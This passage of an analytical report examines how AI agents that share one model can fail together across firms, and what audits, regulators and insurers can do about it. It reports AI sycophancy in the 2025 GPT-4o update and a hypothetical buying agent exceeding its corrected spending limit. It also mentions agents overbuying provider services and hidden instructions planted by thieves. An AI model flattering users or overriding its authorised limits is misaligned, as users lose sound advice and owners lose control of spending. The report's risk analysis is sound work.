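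They measure bad outcomes by expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst outcomes, in this case the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, the separate harms average out to their mean, μ. The shock doesn't average out, because it affects the agents together. If the a_k average 1 and *q* is at most 5%, the expected shortfall of harm per agent approaches

Mq / 0.05 + μ.

In their worked example *M* is 1, *q* is 3% and μ is 0.15, so the average harm per agent is 0.18. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 3% in which the shock happens and harm is 1.15, and another 2% in which harm is only 0.15. The average over that 5% is

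(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5 = 0.75.

This is what Nagaraj and Lee mean by a floor. Adding agents can't bring the figure below 0.75, whereas without the shock it would fall toward 0.15. Since 0.75 is the harm *per agent*, the total harm in a bad year grows with the number of agents. Their simulation of 2,048 agents produced 0.752, but it used the same assumptions as the theorem, so it confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about real agents.

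Agents that imitate each other can raise the floor. If each agent adds to its own harm a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm, the floor is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 would double it to 1.5. Imitation at a constant rate only amplifies an existing common shock. Without one, it raises the average harm in a large fleet but creates no especially bad outcomes. It could create them if agents imitated each other more in bad times than in good ones, even if they ran on different models.

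Nagaraj and Lee call this last possibility a conjecture, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models played a trading game designed to study herding in financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. But models explicitly told to maximize profit began to copy others when copying was profitable. Nobody seems to have tested whether stress makes them copy more.

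### Failures between organizations

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote the August 2026 Australian report for the government, but it doesn't commit the government to any policy. They argue that failures can emerge from interactions between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". When one organization runs all the agents, it can set the rules for all of them. When agents from several organizations meet on a marketplace or platform, each organization controls only its own agents and depends on shared rules for the rest. On the open internet, there may be no common rules.

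In one of their examples, a buying agent is allowed to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During a days-long negotiation, its owner realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Another company is now relying on the order, so the buyer can't simply cancel and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. This shows that a mistake is harder to undo when another company is involved. But the buyer could have prevented this one with a firm-level control, by making its agent check the limit again before committing.

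A second example is harder for any one firm to deal with. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many buying agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. Every purchase stays within the limits its firm authorized, so controls have no deviation to catch, even though the buyers and sellers together may be worse off. Reid and colleagues cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, in which algorithmic trading contributed to a fall that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share prices. Ordinary purchasing is much slower than share trading, so a similar feedback loop would probably need far more automation than most suppliers have now.

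Investigators would also struggle to reconstruct such failures. Each company keeps logs of its own agents, and nobody can combine these logs unless the companies have agreed on a common way to identify agents and record actions.

The Australian report mostly concerns interaction between agents, so it is weaker support for worries about a shared flaw. It lists a common model among the factors that make failures more likely, but the failures in its examples could also happen among agents on different models. Reid and colleagues also consulted people in industry and found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. Interaction across firms is therefore mostly a future risk, while a shared flaw could cause losses today because it requires only that many separate agents use the same model.

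### How large and how likely

The theorem applies to trivial shocks as well as ruinous ones, and it doesn't establish how large a common shock would be or how often one would occur. If the probability of a shock in the worked example were 0.3% instead of 3%, the floor would fall from 0.75 to 0.21. At 3%, if the shock affected only a third of the agents, the floor would be 0.35. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers to be illustrative, and they call estimating the real ones a largely unsolved problem.

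The size of the shock also depends partly on firms' own controls. In the worked example, if a shock would drive every payment agent to its daily cap, halving all the firms' caps would lower *M* from 1 to 0.5 and the floor from 0.75 to 0.45. Nagaraj and Lee's abstract presents less dependence on any single model as the way to lower the floor. Their chapter 2 also allows for prevention, such as sending large irrevocable transfers through a separate path that no agent controls. They argue that detection can't lower the floor for irreversible harm, but a firm can set a preventive limit on its own.

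So the theorem doesn't refute the defenders of firm-level control. The two sides disagree largely about whether firms would set such limits tightly enough when much of the benefit goes to other firms. Nagaraj and Lee argue in a later chapter, also from a theoretical model, that firms would do too little to prevent attacks that can spread between them.

The missing numbers won't come from experience soon. An auditor can draw 59 invoices at random in an afternoon and, if none are bad, be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the invoices are. By the same arithmetic, it would take 59 consecutive years without a common shock to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 5% a year. That assumes the risk stays the same from year to year, which it won't if providers keep replacing their models.

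Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers or brokers, think AI agents change too fast for insurers to wait for past claims to base prices on, as they usually do. They want the industry to cover AI agents with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but advise insurers to exclude accumulation risks that are uninsurable for now, such as losses caused by a failure at a model provider. If insurers follow this advice, the furniture maker may be able to insure against its own agent's isolated mistakes but have to bear the loss itself when the same fault hits many firms at once.

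## The view that control belongs with model providers and pooled oversight

The furniture maker can lower its payment cap, but it rents its model from a provider, and only the provider can repair it. Suppose the model mistakes credit notes for invoices, and 10,000 firms each spend ten hours tracing the error and writing a rule to block it, for a total of 100,000 hours. The provider could correct the model once, or restore the previous version, and the error would stop at every firm, including the ones that never noticed it.

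A central body could also compare the records of many firms to find out whether their mistakes share a cause. It might have better incentives too. Each firm ignores its own tiny contribution to the $1 billion that a thief could take from all 10,000 firms, but a provider or insurer that dealt with all of them would take those contributions into account if it had to bear part of the loss.

People who favor central control can disagree about who should exercise it. Candidates include the provider, outside auditors, government supervisors and insurers. Auditors have the most practice, because they already examine suppliers that firms share, such as payroll services.

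### One audit for many clients

Suppose the furniture maker and 9,999 other firms use the same payables platform, an online service whose agent matches invoices and prepares payments. Each firm's auditor needs to know whether the platform's controls work, but the platform can't host 10,000 auditors. It hires one auditor, whose report goes to all the clients and their auditors. In the United States this is called a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 report, and accountants prepare it using the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2025). The international equivalent is ISAE 3402, whose text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022).

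The platform first describes its system and states its control objectives, such as preparing payments only for invoices that match an order and a delivery. Its auditor checks whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, would meet the objectives. A type 1 report covers only these checks, as of a single date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often by sampling. If she finds failures that could matter to clients, she must report their number and kind and the size of her sample.

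The furniture maker's auditor then decides how far to rely on the report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2601*, a type 1 report can help her understand the platform but doesn't provide evidence that its controls work. A type 2 report can justify less testing on her part if the tests it describes are recent enough and bear on accounts that matter at the furniture maker. She should also ask about the reputation of the platform's auditor. She can't share responsibility for her opinion on the furniture maker's accounts with that auditor, or cite the auditor in it as part of its basis.

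Some controls remain with the client. The platform may assume, for instance, that the furniture maker keeps its list of approved suppliers up to date. The platform's auditor has to identify such controls in her report and state that she tested nothing at the client firms. The furniture maker can also check the platform's work, as in the PCAOB's example of a firm that recalculates some of its outsourced payroll. But the PCAOB adds that effective controls at the client may not be practicable when the supplier initiates, executes and records the transactions. The PCAOB wasn't writing about AI, but its description fits a platform whose agents order, pay and keep the books.

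Sharing an audit saves a lot of work, but part of the saving comes from checking fewer invoices. If each of the 10,000 firms handles 10,000 invoices a year, the platform handles 100 million. If it gets one in a thousand wrong, a shared audit that samples 59 invoices at random will usually include none of the 100,000 bad ones. If each client's auditor sampled 59 instead, their samples would total 590,000 invoices and include about 590 bad ones. The auditors would then have to pool their findings, which they don't normally do.

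### The model as a sub-supplier

The platform rents its model from a provider, which makes the provider a sub-supplier. The PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" stands for "auditing interpretation") gives the platform two ways to treat the sub-supplier's controls. Under the inclusive method, the platform's auditor also covers those controls, which requires the sub-supplier's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves them out. The platform must still describe what the sub-supplier does, but ordinarily doesn't have to name it.

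Compass IT Compliance, in its blog post *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, calls carving out "by far the more common approach" and adds that it shifts responsibility to the client. Under ISAE 3402, however, the audit still covers the platform's own monitoring of its sub-supplier, which may include reading an assurance report on the sub-supplier, if there is one.

Carve-outs make a common cause harder to see. Five competing platforms could rent the same model and receive clean reports, none of which would have to name the model. An audit firm with clients on all five could read every report and not learn that the clients share a model.

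The rules do include a channel for passing on small errors. If the platform's auditor learns of fraud or uncorrected errors that may affect clients, the PCAOB tells her to find out whether the platform has informed them, unless the matter is "clearly inconsequential". If management refuses to tell them, she is to go to the audit committee and, if that fails, consider resigning. The "clearly inconsequential" threshold is much lower than materiality, so this rule is probably the closest existing audit standards come to catching small repeated losses.

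It has two weaknesses when agents do the work. It covers only errors attributable to the supplier's managers or employees, and an AI agent is neither. One could, however, attribute the agent's errors to the people who deployed it. The PCAOB also doesn't specify whether the auditor should judge consequences client by client. Unneeded spending of $60 a month looks inconsequential at the furniture maker, but across 10,000 firms it adds up to $7.2 million a year.

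Rare faults can go unreported under the rule. The PCAOB doesn't require the supplier's auditor to report a design flaw that caused no trouble in the period she examined but might later, though she may suggest that management disclose it. A model seems to have such a flaw if it would misread a kind of invoice that nobody has sent yet.

### Procedures and behavior

Even an inclusive report would be of limited use if it covered only the provider's passwords and backups. Most of what model providers currently publish is of this kind.

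OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, both advertise SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report covers up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Unlike a SOC 1 report, it isn't specifically about clients' financial reporting. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 that covers every category except processing integrity. Neither the portal nor OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which audits cover which products, mentions a SOC 1 report. Anthropic doesn't list one either.

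The missing category, processing integrity, would matter most to a bookkeeper. Linford & Co's *What is Processing Integrity and Who Needs it in their SOC 2?* gives the AICPA's definition, under which processing must be "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized" to meet the supplier's objectives. Because the standard depends on those objectives, a provider whose only objective was to return an answer to every request could meet it with a model that misreads invoices.

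Both companies also follow ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic has a certificate from the audit firm Schellman, and OpenAI has a management system that covers its models. The standard covers how a company runs its AI work, not how often a model pays the wrong supplier. OpenAI also complies with the card industry's security standard for the parts of ChatGPT that support payments. That standard protects payment data but doesn't verify that a payment was owed.

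An audit report could cover a model's behavior if the provider made testing that behavior one of its procedures. Suppose the provider promises not to release an update to accounting customers until the model passes a test on invoices with known answers. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the provider needs 2,995 correct results in a row, because 0.999^2,995 is just under 0.05. A model can process that many invoices quickly, while a person would take weeks. The auditor could then verify that the provider ran the test before each update and held back the updates that failed.

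The result would apply only to invoices like those in the test, so it wouldn't rule out an error on a layout the testers hadn't thought of or a hidden instruction from a thief. Each firm's agent also has its own data and instructions. Still, one such test would give thousands of firms better evidence about ordinary errors than most of them could afford to collect.

Some accounting firms expect reports to develop in this direction. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* interprets processing integrity to include testing models for accuracy and correcting their errors. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast announcement, lists model reliability among the risks to consider in SOC reports. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, and the public can comment until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).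 In November, the AICPA then made a proposal on how suppliers describe their systems, according to the same publication's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026).

The AICPA has also joined with a private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Certifying each agent separately wouldn't by itself show whether the agents share a fault.

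Many of the firms that buy AI would rather check its results themselves. *FEI Releases "AI Framework"* (Financial Executives International, 2026) announced guidance by controllers and chief accounting officers at large US companies, who recommend human oversight and checks on outcomes over trying to audit the inner workings of a "black box". One method is to compare the system's output with test data whose correct answers are known. This is much the same test as the one described above, except that every company has to build its own.

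### Supervisors of critical suppliers

Financial regulators already deal with suppliers whose failure could hurt many firms at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, lets EU authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. They can then demand information, inspect the supplier and make recommendations. The 19 companies on their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

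Under DORA's detailed rules, a 2024 EU regulation on classifying incidents requires a financial firm to treat several small incidents as one major incident if they happen within six months, have the same apparent cause and are together large enough. This approach would be useful well beyond banking, but each firm adds up only its own incidents. If the same model causes one small incident at each of 500 banks, no bank has a second incident to count, so the rule does not combine them into a major one.

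The UK's regime for critical third parties is similar. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system, and the financial regulators then oversee the services that matter. A designated supplier must report incidents that seriously disrupt those services or seriously endanger its customers' data and other assets. This reporting requirement suits a cloud outage much better than a model that answers every request on time but gets one invoice in a thousand wrong.

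Neither regime was designed to protect a furniture maker. If its bank used the same model and a supervisor made the provider fix a fault that had worried the bank, the furniture maker would benefit only by chance.

### Auditors and evaluators at the developer

Some newer measures apply to the companies that train the most capable models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual external audits of these frontier developers from 2028. Whether the audits cover small diversions will depend on what auditors have to look for, and laws on frontier AI have so far concentrated on disasters. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss or damage, from a single incident. Theft by a model that acts without meaningful human oversight can count. But even if all 10,000 firms' losses counted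 as one incident, the $7.2 million a year in unneeded AI services would be less than 1% of the financial threshold. An auditor checking a developer's precautions against catastrophic risk would therefore have little reason to ask about credit notes.

Providers also change their models too quickly for an annual audit to keep up. Outside evaluators embedded in the company could keep up better. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for such evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

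These pledges are part of a debate about how fast companies should develop frontier AI, which doesn't cover customers' bookkeeping. But embedded evaluators could run a test that no customer can. They could give copies of an unreleased model the purchasing records of a thousand imaginary firms and check whether the copies tended to buy more of the provider's services than the firms needed. Someone would have to ask them to run the test, and the provider would have to let them publish the result.

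### What insurers propose

Insurers see many firms and pay for some of their losses, so they are closer than most to being a central body with good incentives. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and near misses, combining public reports with insurers' claims and their customers' private data. Trout and colleagues also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. For voluntary, anonymous reports, they suggest a database at NIST, the US standards agency, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

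Trout and colleagues' best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims against anesthesiologists and used them to develop safer practices. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply. But hospitals know when a patient has died under anesthesia, and the family is likely to make a claim. A firm that pays a plausible bogus invoice may never learn that it was bogus, so it would have nothing to report.

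Deductibles hide more of the small losses. If the furniture maker's policy has a $10,000 deductible, the firm has no reason to claim for a bogus payment of $4,800, so the payment never enters the claims data. An aggregation clause determines when several losses count as one, and Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies specify what losses must have in common to be combined. Under a suitable clause, if one firm made ten bogus payments with the same cause, they might count as a single loss of $48,000, well above the deductible. The clause would not help if the payments were spread across ten firms. Near-miss reports could reveal those losses if firms sent them.

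Accumulation models are more promising for measuring the common cause. An insurer would record which of its customers depend on which AI models and estimate what it would owe if one of those models failed. Most insurers are far from doing this. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to help develop "circuit-breakers" for the agent economy, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

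The advice to exclude losses from failures at model providers partly works against this. The exclusion makes sense for an insurer that could otherwise face thousands of claims in a week, but firms have less reason to report losses that their policies don't cover, and insurers have much less reason to prevent them. Insurers would still have some interest in these failures, because to refuse a claim they have to show that the fault was in the model. Trout and colleagues point out that such exclusions are unenforceable without adequate logs. The exclusion could therefore lead to better records of these failures, even though they are uninsured.

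Trout and three of his coauthors on the report work for AIUC, the company behind the new certification, and the report urges insurers to consider the standards a customer has been audited against. AIUC also produced the estimate that a failure to insure AI agents could cost the United States about $200 billion in output over a decade. Because AIUC sells certification and insurance, readers should be more cautious about its claims that AI needs them. This commercial interest doesn't make a shared database a bad idea, and many of the other contributors come from universities, insurers and research groups.

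### What a provider can and can't see

All of these proposals need someone to recognize a wrong payment, which the model provider is often badly placed to do. If the furniture maker's agent sends the model only the hinge invoice, the provider can check the arithmetic but can't tell whether anyone ordered the hinges or received them, so a bogus invoice can look the same as a real one.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, conclude that nobody in the AI supply chain has complete information. For payments, though, a company between the provider and the customer may have enough. A payables platform can hold the order, the delivery record and the client's later corrections. If it noticed clients repeatedly correcting the same mistake, it could send the examples to the provider, which could fix the model. This would address small repeated deviations more directly than any of the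 regimes above, but the platform would need a reason to report its own product's errors.

Confidentiality limits how much anyone can share. The furniture maker doesn't want its competitors to learn what it pays for hinges, and it may have promised its suppliers not to disclose their terms. The provider's SOC 2 report, if it covers confidentiality and privacy, is partly about how well the provider protects such information. Reading every customer's invoices to look for errors would conflict with much of that protection. Firms could instead send only the model version, the type of error, the date and the amount, which would be enough to count similar errors but often not to explain them.

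A provider may also have a reason not to investigate. In the example of the unneeded AI services, the $7.2 million a year is revenue for the provider, so investigating would be awkward even if nobody at the company intended the result. This is a good argument for giving the job to someone outside, such as an auditor or an embedded evaluator.

Central control can itself create a common cause of failure across firms. A provider that blocks suspicious payments for all its customers will block legitimate ones everywhere if it gets the rule wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

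Releasing changes in stages reduces this danger. Suppose an update causes a bad payment at 1% of firms each month, and the provider first sends it to 100 of its 10,000 customers. There is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of the 100 makes a bad payment in the first month, and with 1,000 firms in the trial it is almost certain. The trial works only if the bookkeeper at one of those firms notices the payment and reports it to the provider.

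## How strongly agents on one model go wrong together

A provider that fixes a fault for all its customers does the most good when many of them have it. That number depends on how many firms' agents run on the same model and how often those agents make the same mistake. There are rough figures for how widely firms share models. Evidence on how similar their agents' mistakes are is much more limited, and most of it comes from settings other than bookkeeping.

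### What "over 80%" counts

Trout and colleagues' claim that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments comes from a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business use, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

These are shares of spending, not of deployments. Menlo and a research firm asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies what share of their AI work used each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use, so a company that spends $1 million a year on AI programming tools counts about as much as 1,000 companies that each spend $1,000 on reading invoices. Programming is a very large part of this market, and Anthropic had an estimated 54% of spending on programming, so the shares among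 payment agents could be quite different. Many of the deployments also aren't agents. By Menlo's count, only 16% of deployments at large companies and 27% at startups could plan, act and adapt to the results.

Other estimates of market share differ. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the same three companies at 32%, 25% and 20%, totaling 77%. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, put Anthropic at 7.3% and thought the market was fragmenting. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it ranks first, but Menlo and Langfuse also looked at different customers, which could explain the gap by itself.

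A provider's share covers all of its models, so a single model's share is usually smaller. If firms were divided among providers in the same proportions as spending in Menlo's figures, two firms picked at random would share one of the three big providers about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²). If each provider's customers were also split evenly among four of its models, the two firms would share a model only about 7% of the time.

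Even if only 7% of pairs of firms share a model, that could be enough to matter. Suppose pairs that share a model have a correlation of 0.1 and all other pairs have none. The average correlation over all pairs is then 0.007, and with 10,000 firms, the standard deviation of the yearly number of affected firms is about eight times what it would be under independence. But the 0.1 is made up, and the real correlation can't be found from a market survey.

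### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

The best data on firms that share decision software come from hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) warned that if every employer or lender uses the same algorithm, their failures can be correlated, and some applicants may be rejected by all of them.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A score of 1 means independence. When failures are rare, a high score can go with a low correlation (ρ). For two systems that each fail 1% of the time, a score of 2 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.01.

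In the first experiment, simple prediction models trained on the same credit or census records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

The results for foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, systems built on an image model called CLIP and systems trained from scratch had to tell whether a celebrity in a photo was wearing earrings or a necklace. The systems trained from scratch shared the most failures, which surprised the researchers. Among the systems that used CLIP, keeping the model fixed and training only a small classifier on top produced more shared failures than retraining the whole model. Keeping the model fixed also produced the most shared failures in tests on text, but there a method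 that changed less than 0.1% of the model's parameters produced about as few as full retraining. So a firm's own adaptation can affect how many failures it shares with others, but the amount of the model it changes poorly predicts the size of the effect. These were small models doing simple classification, and the text experiments compared failure rates by gender instead of following individuals.

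Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues, in *Generative AI Governance*, studied something closer to many firms adapting one model. They used 2014 to 2018 records from eight US firms to identify 25,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at more than one of the firms, with 65,000 applications in total. They trained a separate copy of Meta's LLaMA-2 on each firm's hiring data. The eight copies were about as accurate as standard statistical models but, unlike those models, tended to wrongly reject the same people.

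Training each copy of the model on its firm's own data didn't prevent correlated errors, though it might have been expected to make the copies less alike. The unadapted model's errors were uncorrelated, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it could barely predict whom the firms would call back. That explanation seems incomplete, since a model that predicts badly can still make consistent errors. The findings are preliminary and don't include the size of the correlation. A "wrong" rejection means only that the firm itself had called the person back.

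The largest study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used hiring software from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each client, using the game results of at least 50 of that client's current employees as examples of what to look for.

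Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3% of these people would have got four negative recommendations. The excess remained when the researchers allowed for each position's own rejection rate. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, most of which probably didn't share a vendor.

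Separate models from one vendor can therefore produce correlated decisions, but the decisions in this study were far from identical. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52 models. Fortune (2026) reported that co-author Kathleen Creel worries a dominant vendor's quirks can spread across a whole sector.

The 10% figure is not a reliable estimate for payments. A rejection isn't necessarily an error, and some people may have been unsuitable for all four jobs. pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against the applicant several times. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion at all. Invoices, by contrast, usually have a right answer, which makes shared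 errors easier to identify.

### The same agent, run again

Copies of a model don't always give the same answer, even with identical instructions and documents. Providers process requests in batches and spread them over many machines, which introduces small differences. Running an agent repeatedly on one task shows how much its answers vary, and gives a rough idea of how alike two firms' agents could be if the firms had everything else in common.

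In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, in ten simulated bookkeeping environments. Each model failed all eight of its attempts on at least 78.5% of the tasks.

Repeated attempts tend to succeed on the same tasks, as well as fail on the same ones. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt was at most 21.5%, and if its attempts had succeeded at that rate regardless of the task, it would have passed all eight on about five tasks in a million.

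Agents on one model fail together partly because some tasks are so hard that many different models, or a tired clerk, would fail them too. Agents that fail the same task can also make different mistakes. The best model met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on average, so failed attempts often contained correct work, and two of them could go wrong in different places. For example, if one copy pays a credit note and another files it under the wrong month, both have failed, but only the first has lost money.

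*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports running three models three times each on database tasks. Overall pass rates were stable, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. Results varied between runs on only 7 tasks for one model and 21 or 22 for the others, and most of the remaining failures recurred in every run. Stable pass rates alone would not show that the same tasks kept failing, since a model could fail the same number of tasks each time but different ones.

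*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives a reason to think better models won't remove shared errors. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the erroneous attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight agents on other models, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents built spreadsheets much more reliably but didn't misread less often. A misreading seems more likely than a construction error to recur wherever the same confusing wording appears, though the benchmark didn't test this.

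### When firms give different instructions

Real firms don't run identical agents. The furniture maker might tell its agent to check every credit note against the original bill, while the dental supplier just tells its agent to process the mail.

Such differences can change results. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave agents two versions of each task, one that left them more freedom and one that specified the source, method and form of the answer. Agents were generally more accurate with the more specific version. Wording changes alone have had less consistent effects. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) tried 15 variations of the instructions for simulated traders reacting to European Central Bank press conferences and got fairly stable results. But the paper also cites earlier work by Sclar and colleagues in which small format changes shifted performance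 by up to 76 percentage points. In the decision experiments of *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT-4o showed much the same patterns when the researchers varied its settings.

These experiments mostly measure average behavior, which can change a lot without making errors much less correlated. Suppose the dental supplier's agent misreads 20 invoices in 1,000, and better instructions cut the furniture maker's agent from 20 errors to 10, halving the firm's losses. If the dental supplier's agent also misreads those 10 invoices, the correlation between the two agents' errors is still about 0.7.

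Firms may also differ less than they could. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought rather than built 76% of their AI applications, and that few trained models on their own data. Two firms that buy the same payables product may share both the agent's model and most of its instructions.

### One update for everyone

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI says the update had reached users by April 25. It changed the model's system prompt late on April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about four days.

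Users noticed the change in ordinary conversations and complained publicly. The fault had got through OpenAI's pre-release tests and a trial of the new version with a small share of users, both of which had looked good. Some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but it had no specific test for sycophancy.

The case is strong evidence that one change can alter a model's behavior for a huge number of people almost at once. It doesn't provide a value for ρ, because users asked different questions and nobody counted how many got the same bad advice. Firms can partly protect themselves against sudden changes by building their agents on a fixed version of a model, where the provider offers one.

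### How to measure ρ

None of these experiments put payment agents into many different firms and counted how often they made the same mistake. A direct test could do this with, say, 100 simulated firms that all use the same model, each with its own suppliers, contracts, ledger, instructions and approval limits. Some should use the same ready-made product, because real firms do.

The researchers would then write 1,000 payment situations, such as a credit note with an unusual layout or a supplier that changes its date format, and adapt each one to every firm's records. With one run per firm and situation, the test would take 100,000 runs. *FinBalance* (2026) already provides part of what is needed, a generator that combines business scenarios, documents and accounting rules written by people into new cases, adds misleading or contradictory documents, and calculates the correct entries. Researchers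 would have to add the differences between firms and let the agents prepare payments.

For one kind of deviation, such as paying a credit note, let *p* be the share of runs in which it occurs. Let *r* be the share of cases in which two different firms facing the same situation both make it. If the firms have similar rates of deviation, then

ρ = (r − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

If two agents with a *p* of 1% were independent, both would make the deviation in 0.01% of cases. If both made it in 0.11% of cases, ρ would be about 0.1.

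Part of this correlation would come from the documents, because anyone can misread a badly smudged invoice. To find out how much the shared model contributes, researchers should repeat the test with firms using different models. Even this comparison could understate the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) both found that models from different providers share some errors. It would also be useful to compare the agents with a group of human clerks, and to run each firm's agent several times on the same situation. If two runs at one firm agree much more often than runs at two different firms, the firms' own instructions and records are reducing the correlation.

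In a test, the number of situations matters more than the number of firms. Suppose 1% of situations fool every agent and the rest fool none. A test with 100 random situations would miss all the bad ones 37% of the time (0.99^100), whether it simulated 100 firms or 10,000. A test with 1,000 situations would almost certainly find some. But if none of the 1,000 caused trouble, researchers could only be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of situations do. The margin of error should therefore be based on the number of situations, since basing it on 100,000 runs can make the result look much more precise than it is.

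Simulated invoices may also leave out whatever confuses agents in practice. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing exposure to real consequences. They were writing for single organizations, but the approach would work here too. Real firms could let an agent prepare payments while their staff still decided what to pay, then pool the cases where the agent and staff disagreed. Someone would have to check who was right in each case, and repeat the exercise when the provider changed the model.

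## Whether small tolerated losses add up across firms

A test like that would measure how often firms share a mistake, but not how much money is at stake. Part of the worry about shared models is that an amount too small to matter to one firm's auditor becomes enormous if 10,000 firms lose it. The multiplication is correct, but the total is easy to misread because the amount an auditor may overlook, the amount a firm loses, and the amount a thief could keep are all different.

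### Five percent of five percent

Take 10,000 imaginary firms, each with a pre-tax profit of $10 million. The international auditing standard on materiality gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example of a suitable figure for a manufacturer, according to ICAEW's *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Materiality at each firm is then $500,000. (The furniture maker, with a figure of $1 million, would be about twice as profitable.) Auditors also set a "clearly trivial" line, below which they needn't even record an error they find. ICAEW reports that they generally put it at up to 5% of materiality, which here is $25,000. The totals are

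10,000 × $500,000 = $5 billion

10,000 × $25,000 = $250 million.

Both sums assume that every auditor uses the full 5% and that every firm has an error exactly at that limit in the same year.

Neither 5% figure is a fixed rule, and the true tolerances could be higher. In one of ICAEW's worked examples, a company with revenue of £13.6 million makes only £161,000 before tax, so the auditor bases materiality on revenue instead and sets it at £140,000, or 87% of the profit. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements* that the figures auditors actually used don't simply follow 5% of pre-tax income. A review by the FRC found that auditors mostly chose the highest materiality their firm's guidance allowed. For *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),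 the US markets regulator. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they may not be typical.

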